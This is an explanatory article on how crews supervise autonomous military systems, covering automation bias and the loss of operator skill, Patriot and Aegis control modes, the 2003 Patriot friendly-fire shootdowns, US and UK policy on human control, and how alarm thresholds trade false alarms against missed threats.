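# Supervising autonomous military systems: data overload, machine speed and operator skill

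## What it means to supervise an autonomous military system

Supervising an autonomous military system means overseeing a machine that carries out most of a military task by itself. The machine may search the sky for missiles, fly a drone or sort intelligence into a list of possible targets. A person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. Air-defence units and navies have worked this way for decades. Drone units and the headquarters staffs who choose targets have started to do so more recently.

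### An air-defence crew at work

Three soldiers sit in the control station of a Patriot battery, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. When the radar detects an object, the system opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity. The crew sees the object only as a symbol on a screen. The symbol depends on how well the track matches a target profile, the set of features that the system or its users use to decide whether something is a target. The profile for a ballistic missile includes high speed and a steep descent, while the profile for a hostile aircraft includes failure to answer the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

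What happens next depends on the control mode. In one mode, the soldiers are in the loop, and the battery cannot fire until one of them approves. In the automatic mode, they are on the loop, and the battery fires unless one of them stops it. With the same crew and radar picture, confusion or delay therefore leads the battery to hold its fire in the first mode and shoot in the second. Mistakenly holding fire can let through a missile that kills people the battery protects. Mistakenly shooting can cause fratricide, an accidental attack by a force on its own or allied personnel, as when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003.

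The crew needs situation awareness to choose well. This means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and foreseeing what it will do next. Reading the symbol provides only perception. A soldier who sees a track coming down towards the base has perceived it, but does not understand it without knowing that a friendly patrol returns by that route at that hour.

The crew also needs vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare events over a long watch, and most watches pass without such an event. When a symbol with a hostile label does appear, the crew may show automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. Experimenters have studied this habit in several professions. Following a machine with a good record is sensible most of the time, but such machines tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail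 in unusual or ambiguous situations they were not built for. A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore little evidence that the machine will correctly identify a strange track in the middle of a battle.

Automation and autonomy are harder to define. Automation is the broader term and covers any task that a machine does in place of a person. Autonomy usually means that the machine also chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, as a drone does when it plans its own route. The US military defines an autonomous weapon by its function, as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute). This definition doesn't require the weapon to be sophisticated. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has mounted on its ships since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles,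 meets it with fairly simple rules.

Other governments use different definitions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records no agreed definition in international forums. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats this as a gap that the Pentagon's push for AI has exposed. A list of what the person can still do at each step is more useful than the label for judging a particular system.

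### Three kinds of system

When an air defence system can fire by itself, the operator's main role is to veto its shots. Militaries build these systems because missiles can arrive in salvos, faster than a crew could approve shots one at a time. The more important human decisions come before the attack, when a commander chooses whether to switch the system to automatic, for which part of the sky, against which target profiles and for how long. Their task is also easier than that of most weapons, because they usually aim at objects rather than people and defend a known place.

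Drones require more continuous work. According to CSIS, a typical strike in Ukraine with one first-person-view drone, a small aircraft flown by live video, takes three to six people. A pilot flies it, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack. The crew depends on a radio link that jamming, hills or distance can cut. Automation could reduce the number of people needed and let the mission continue when the link is lost. But if a drone finishes its approach alone, nobody can approve or stop the attack in those last seconds, so any human judgement about the strike must come before the link is lost.

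Reports differ on how much autonomy armed forces have adopted. The CSIS analysts write that no one has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. But later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Their narrower claim, that target recognition and navigation aids are now routine in Ukraine, is safer to rely on.

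An operator supervising a group of drones gives each one a goal and then attends to whichever needs help, rather than flying them directly. Fan-out is the maximum number of autonomous vehicles one operator can manage without leaving any of them waiting too long.

A decision support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions but does not fire. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the deputy secretary of defense made a formal programme in March 2026. Its users read, compare, choose and approve, so they are in the loop by design. But the person approving a target may know it only through the software that proposed it, so these systems may be more worrying than they look. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported testimony to Congress in September 2026 that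 human approval may not be enough to secure control over such decisions.

The CSIS analysts would deal with this by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs the force. They have a point, since a rule that covers only the drone or the missile misses the software that chose to send it. But they give two different definitions, and a regulator would have to pick one. The first covers systems that can select and engage targets without an operator, which would still leave out software that only recommends. The second covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would make a good part of a headquarters' software count as a weapon.

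### Data, speed and know-how

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and Michael Funk named three ethical difficulties in this cooperation between people and machines. The first is data. The machines collect and interpret large amounts of it, and someone must be responsible for who can access it and for the target profiles it produces. The second is speed, because machines may act faster than a person can judge. The third is know-how. People decide using bodily skill and improvisation, while machines use models that programmers wrote in advance, and someone must settle which prevails when they disagree. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so other evidence is needed to show how large each difficulty is in a real control station.

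The classic argument about know-how comes from "Ironies of Automation", published in 1983 by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a job because people are slow and make mistakes, she argued, but they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify. The operator must still handle everything else, including faults, odd combinations and events that nobody foresaw. Automation thus takes away the easy part of the job, which was the operator's daily practice, and leaves the hard part.

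Operators lose skill with controls they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be effectively inexperienced by the time an alarm sounds. Someone who runs a plant by hand knows what it has been doing for the past hour, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to work that out while the fault gets worse. People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which people could not keep effective watch over a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour.

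She also saw a difficulty in having the operator check the computer. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to make sure it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The Patriot crew, for example, can only judge whether "hostile missile" looks plausible for a track the software has already classified.

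Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and flight decks rather than weapons crews, but her argument carries over well, and in one respect the military case looks worse. A plant operator gets some feedback on every shift, while an air-defence crew may go through a whole posting without a real engagement, and so without learning whether its judgement is any good. The loss of skill she described matters most when the supervisor has to act. It is not a case against automation as such, because a crew that had to fight off a salvo by hand would lose the battle even with its skills intact.

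### Rules on human control

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

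American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Commanders can exercise some judgement without approving each shot, for example by deciding where and when to switch on an automatic air defence. The directive exempts certain defences of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. The exempt systems protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision.

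The directive defines weapons that can fire without further intervention and sets conditions for approving them, but Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one told reporters that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with its text. When the 2023 version came out, a defence official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

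The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline. News coverage up to early December contains no report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest one known. The memorandum calls for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, which is close to supervisory control, and it holds commanders accountable, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

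Silence in the press does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon revised a related doctrine, on choosing targets, without public disclosure in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes present practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

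The two sides of that exchange may mean different things by "in the loop". An officer who approves a strike proposed by software is in the loop by the ordinary definition, since nothing fires without approval, but the officer did not initiate the strike. A more useful question is what the system does if the officer does not respond.

There is some evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance, though not on the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI encourages. Four said their project's requirements did not align with that memorandum.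 Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, supervision requires at least monitoring, and a project team that has not planned for it will find it hard to add later.

Britain's rule is similarly flexible. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. As with the American rule, an outsider cannot tell from the wording how much involvement a given weapon needs. The ministry also says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

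In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, called on states to agree binding rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also proposed requiring effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC is concerned that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when, and believes that a decision about a human life should not rest solely on a match between sensor data and a profile.

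This position does not bind states, and following it would restrict which weapons they could use. They could keep the Patriot battery, within limits, because it fires at aircraft and missiles, though crewed aircraft are a less clear case than missiles. They would have to give up a drone that selects soldiers as targets on its own, even on a front where jamming cuts any link to a human operator and the enemy has not accepted the same restriction. The American directive would permit that drone if it passed senior review and its design allowed appropriate human judgement.

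## Dividing the work between crew and machine

Rules that call for appropriate human judgement do not specify which parts of an engagement the machine should perform. An engagement runs from the first radar return to the missile's impact, and designers seldom automate all of it to the same degree. A system may classify aircraft on its own but wait for a person before it fires.

### Four stages and four settings

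An air defence engagement has four stages. The radar detects an object and opens a track. The track must then be classified, for instance as an airliner, a friendly fighter or a ballistic missile. A person or a machine decides whether to shoot, and finally the battery fires and guides the missile. These stages match the four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In their model, each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

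An older scale placed automation on a single line of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. It cannot describe a Patriot battery that classifies tracks by itself and then waits for a soldier to approve the shot. Automation can also increase human control, although a single line suggests that it always reduces it. For example, a radar that discards weather clutter leaves its crew with more control over the tracks that matter.

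For practical purposes, each stage can have one of four settings. The machine can inform, showing data for the person to interpret. It can recommend an answer, which the person may reject or replace. It can act only after the person approves, with the person "in the loop", or act unless the person stops it, with the person "on the loop".

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two engagement modes for the Patriot battery. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. The table describes both modes in the terms above, for a crew that has also switched on automatic identification, which is a separate choice.

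| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Machine acts by itself | Machine acts by itself |
| Classifying | Machine labels the track unless the crew overrides it | Machine labels the track unless the crew overrides it |
| Deciding | Machine recommends, by ranking the threats | Machine acts unless stopped |
| Firing | Machine acts on approval | Machine acts unless stopped |

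The two modes differ only in the last two rows, so a wrong label enters both in the same way. The crew can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

### Choosing a setting for each stage

The main criteria in the 2000 model for evaluating a proposed division of work are its effects on operators' workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria. This order makes sense because the result of an engagement depends on the crew as well as the machine, and a reliability figure covers only the machine.

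Detection is the easiest stage to hand over to the machine. No crew could turn raw radar returns into dozens of tracks by hand, and a false track does no harm as long as someone can still discard it.

Classifying needs more caution because every later step depends on it. Automatic classification suits objects that resemble nothing else in that part of the sky. When two target profiles overlap, as those of a diving missile and a landing aircraft can, it is safer for the machine to recommend a label, show how well the track fits it, and let the crew mark the track as unknown.

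How much of the decision to shoot should be left to the machine depends on the time available and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a wrong shot would kill a friendly pilot and holding fire would let a missile fall on empty desert, the machine should wait for approval. If the missile is heading for a barracks and will arrive before anyone can approve a shot, it may be better to let the machine fire unless a person stops it. Once a person has decided to shoot, firing can be automatic, since nobody can steer an interceptor by hand, but the crew should be able to abort.

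All these choices depend on how reliable the machine will be in actual use. Planners can allow for a machine that errs at random, say on one track in a thousand in all conditions. A brittle machine is harder to plan for because its errors cluster in the ambiguous cases. Operators have to handle those cases, and Hawley points out that they can do so only if they have the time and expertise.

The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's suggestion that models like the four-stage scheme may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, because the results depend on more than how people process information. The Patriot case supports this view, since army habits and missing radios mattered as much as the control mode. The scheme is still useful for finding out who does what, but it cannot predict whether a crew will do its part well. Hawley recommends trials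 of prototypes with expert operators for that purpose.

### A mode inherited from Safeguard

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave Safeguard permission to begin, the computer fought most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard's mission, which was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error.

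Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where the chance of misidentifying a track is much greater. Its automatic mode nevertheless kept the original's all-or-nothing character. Hawley's main criticism is that it has few "decision leverage points", places where the crew can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The crew could let the machine proceed or stop it, but could do little in between, such as setting it to treat one doubtful kind of track more cautiously.

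The Army knew of the problem early. Hawley took part in studies from the late 1970s until Patriot entered service in 1984, and their findings supported the view that the system's algorithms were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft. The first guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

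The Army changed its mind because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ones, and these engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the officials he approached.

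### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March GMT, the date some accounts give), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

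The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. Patriot's profile for this threat was very broad because it was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado matched it when it began its descent. The British board thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

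The profile also included the lack of a reply to the coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and the battery got no reply when it queried the Tornado. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedure for failed equipment. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

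The soldiers had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. According to the military news report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that they had followed the rules of engagement, and its investigators found no negligence.

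According to the British account, the crew decided to launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If so, human approval was required and did not save the aircraft. Approval could have helped only if it had added something the machine lacked, such as knowledge of the return route or a few more seconds. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

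### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further missile was fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby, so no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave the crews a control point that the designers had not provided.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled the path of a ballistic missile.

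At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account he only wanted to prepare. But he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. When the first available launcher came to ready, the system fired. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, but there was none, and it found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

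Central Command's summary describes the last step differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a missile to the command centre, which accepted the report. A second battery then also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others involved more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. In this version the launch was deliberate, while in Hawley's the director gave an order whose effect he did not foresee.

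Hawley's version explains more about how the controls worked, and he studied the official inquiries' documents when he led the Army's assessment of the shootdowns. But he published it 14 years after the event, and the public record does not settle what the director meant. In both accounts, the error began with the classification. The Central Command summary adds that agreement between batteries gave false confidence. Two radars of the same type, running the same software, can make the same mistake, so a second radar's report is much weaker evidence than a pilot's sighting or a friendly flight plan.

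### The error rate and the official findings

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine hit Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The fratricide rate was 18%. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so two in 11 is the better measure of its wrongful shots.

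The rate is much lower when measured against all the aircraft that Patriot might have shot down. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, so the two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. This lower rate measures the danger to a pilot on a given flight, while the 18% indicates how much a crew should have trusted a decision to fire.

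The board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, many of the missile warnings from even a very accurate classifier are false. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missile labels over 41,000 sorties. There were nine real missiles, so nearly one missile label in three would be wrong.

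The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the various air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust them, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

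In his 2007 review, Hawley blames earlier mistakes. He calls Patriot a case of "undisciplined automation", which left the operators with whatever the machine could not handle, much as Bainbridge had warned. Nobody had paid much attention to what these tasks were, whether people could do them, or how they affected the reliability of the crew and machine together. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the warning did not reach the crews.

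The Air Force, which already had operational control of the Patriot units, responded immediately by forbidding them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the sky than the crew that fired on the Tornado. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley thought the change took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested in that war. The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

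Moving the decision upwards also left the classification stage unchanged. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong, but similar errors recurred in tests of later software.

### Adjustable settings in Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot's modes with the settings on Aegis, the US Navy system that defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Aegis gives its crews a finer choice of settings, which the Navy calls doctrines. Each doctrine automates a particular part of the work.

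Three of the doctrines concern identification, and the crew can switch each on alone or with the others. The IFF doctrine sends the coded query automatically within a chosen geographic area. The Identification doctrine labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile according to their location, speed, course and IFF reply. Drop-Track removes false tracks, such as those from weather, from the display. Two more doctrines cover engagement. Under Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, the system points out threatening targets and leaves the crew to engage them. Under Auto-Special, the system fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless a person halts it.

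A captain can therefore automate the routine queries in one area, keep identification manual and reserve automatic fire for a narrow kind of threat, which comes close to choosing a setting for each stage. But Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two systems work very similarly, and their comparison lists separate identification and engagement modes for Patriot too. Patriot therefore seems less all-or-nothing than Hawley describes, though his complaint is mainly about what the crew can do once automatic engagement is running.

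The two services differed more in how they used their equipment. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but it also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A Navy crew following that instruction could also have shot down the Tornado.

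The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the worst accident of this kind either. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis's readings correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. Kahn and colleagues attribute the harm to too little trust in the machine. Ding blames the design more than the crew, because the display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the sailors had to work it out from successive readings during a fight. His explanation fits the facts better, since the crew had no settled policy of ignoring the computer. Leaving a stage to people works only if the machine presents information in a form they can use under pressure.

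### The case for automatic fire

When a defence does not fire, the incoming missile can kill far more people than the two Patriot shootdowns did. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. More human control would not have helped, because the cause was a timing error that built up in the software when the computer ran for a long time without a restart.

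The argument for automatic fire is strongest in a saturation attack, when the incoming salvo is too large for a crew to approve each defensive shot. Even Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation.

Hawley also warns about crews that keep the machine in automatic mode and then interfere too much. If they do not trust it, they may block correct shots and let missiles through. He bases this warning on his experience and cites no battle lost this way. It is still plausible, especially after a friendly-fire accident, when crews and commanders have good reason to hesitate. The Air Force's restriction after the second shootdown reflected the same distrust at the command level, and it did no harm only because no more Iraqi missiles came.

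Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else is not enough as a compromise, because it depends on the machine labelling tracks correctly. When the F/A-18 was lost, the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the system had labelled the false track as one.

Commanders therefore need limits that do not depend on the label. They can restrict automatic fire to a sector closed to friendly aircraft, or to the minutes after a separate sensor has detected a launch. They can also keep returning aircraft in corridors where the battery must wait for approval to fire. However, closed airspace hampers the air force, and an enemy may attack through the corridor. These limits also require communication between the battery and flight planners, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had far too little of it.

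### Signs that a division of work is wrong

The best time to look for faults is before the purchase. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that bear on safety were made at the concept stage. For newer weapons, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American AI policy advocacy group, treats brittleness as a design problem rather than an operator problem and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That may be slightly too strong, because the Army did change Patriot's software and displays after 2003, although three people had died by then.

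A buyer can start by asking the supplier for a written list of the tasks the crew must do when the machine can't handle a situation, with test results for each task. If the supplier answers that the operator will monitor the system and step in when necessary, nobody has divided the work. Hawley found that officials often considered a weapon to be under "positive human control" if there was "a warm body" at the console.

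If everything on the approving person's screen comes from the same radar and software that produced the label, the approval adds little besides delay. The crew needs at least one independent source, such as flight plans or a voice link to air controllers, and a rule for what to do when that source fails.

A command whose meaning changes with the control mode is dangerous, particularly when the person giving it cannot see which mode the subordinate unit is in. "Bring your launchers to ready", for example, was an order to prepare in one mode and in effect an order to fire in another.

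Workarounds by users are another warning. Commanders in Iraq put their launchers on standby because the automatic mode gave them no better way to take a second look. Ding reports that sailors on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, regularly switched off the steering touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. Such habits show where the designers put a control in the wrong place, and they can create new hazards. Complaints from people outside the crew are also informative. Pilots were afraid to fly in airspace that Patriot covered because its radars locked on to them so often.

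Finally, the default mode may have been designed for a different kind of battle. A commander should compare the traffic the designers assumed with the traffic the battery will face, and check again when either changes. If a setting meant for a heavy missile attack is still on when nearly everything overhead is friendly, the crew should take the battery out of automatic fire until the threat returns.

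## Deciding what data the operator sees

A Patriot crew that takes its battery out of automatic fire has to judge the tracks itself, using only what appears on its screens. Engineers, analysts and commanders have already decided much of what the screens show by writing target profiles, maintaining databases and setting filters. More data often helps the crew. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado lacked a flight plan and a proper voice link, and either might have saved the aircraft. But when a crew receives more data than it can use, which is called information overload, the extra data makes its decisions worse.

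### How more data can worsen a decision

People can attend closely to only one or two streams of information at a time. An operator with a video feed, a map, two radio channels and several text chats has to switch among them, leaving some unwatched. More sensors also produce more false alarms, which someone must check before dismissing. A report that contradicts what everyone already believes is easy to miss among dozens that seem to support that belief.

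American forces lost a report of this kind before a helicopter strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed three vehicles for more than three hours because a special forces team on the ground feared an attack. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported by text chat that they could see children. The drone crew disputed this, and later messages referred to adolescents instead. The ground commander came to believe the vehicles carried fighters, and helicopters fired on them about 12 kilometres from his team. The Army's inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the strike killed up to 23 civilians and wounded 12.

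McHale found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles. He blamed command posts for failing to give the commander proper analysis, and the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting". He concluded that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. Military officials who spoke to reporters Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel in 2011 put more weight on overload, because the crew had been watching video while keeping up with dozens of text messages and radio exchanges.

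The crew saw the message and argued with it, so McHale's explanation fits better than overload, which explains how a crew can miss a message. The clutter probably did make it easier for the doubt to get lost between Florida and the ground commander, but fewer chat windows alone would not have prevented this. A display could keep a report such as "possible children" beside the target, with the name of the person who made it, until someone with authority resolves it. This would delay some justified strikes.

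### False alarms and missed threats

Suppose a system holds 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. An operator who knows that the classifier is "95% accurate" may well assume that an alarm is 95% likely to be right.

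If a share *p* of the tracks is hostile, and the classifier flags a share *s* of the hostile tracks and a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, most alarms are false even if *f* is also small.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of alarms by requiring a track to match the target profile more closely, but it makes the classifier miss hostile tracks that match poorly. The rates below for the two stricter settings are also invented.

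| Threshold | Hostile tracks caught | Hostile tracks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Stricter (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Strictest (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 86% |

Moving from the original setting to the stricter one removes about 40 false alarms but misses 1.5 more threats, or about 26 fewer false alarms per extra miss. The next move removes only about 4.5 false alarms per extra miss. A commander should therefore accept the first move if a missed threat does less harm than 26 false alarms, and the second only if it does less harm than 4.5.

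The harm a false alarm does depends on the control mode. With a crew in the loop, most false alarms only distract the crew, but in automatic mode a false alarm can lead the system to destroy a friendly aircraft. An alarm threshold that suits one mode may be badly wrong for the other, so a crew that changes mode should also check the threshold.

A second source of information can work better than a stricter threshold. Suppose another sensor, with the same error rates but independent errors, checks the original 59 alarms. It would confirm about 9 of the hostile tracks and 2.5 of the harmless ones, so 78% of the confirmed alarms would be right and the two sensors together would miss about one threat in ten. The benefit disappears if both sensors make the same mistakes, as two Patriot radars did before the loss of the F/A-18.

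The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the classifier. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, 68% of the alarms at the original setting would be correct. Tests on a range full of targets therefore overstate how reliable a system's alarms will be in service, where most traffic is friendly or civilian.

A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish misses from false alarms. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the current software. Even when new, they were not enough to set a threshold, because a buyer also needs to know how often the software mistook a harmless object for a target.

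### Who writes the target profile

A threshold sets how closely an object must match the target profile. Coeckelbergh and Funk ask who creates such profiles and who will be held responsible when a deficient one leads to unlawful or accidental killing. Engineers usually contribute knowledge of what the sensors can measure, intelligence analysts of what the enemy owns, and the local commander of what else moves through the area. Patriot's overly broad profile for anti-radiation missiles made poor use of what analysts knew and hardly any use of what a local commander could have added.

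One officer should therefore sign off on each profile and on where and when crews may use it. The signed document should list harmless objects that could also match the profile. A unit can easily test for such false matches by running a week of recorded friendly and civilian traffic through the profile and counting the matches.

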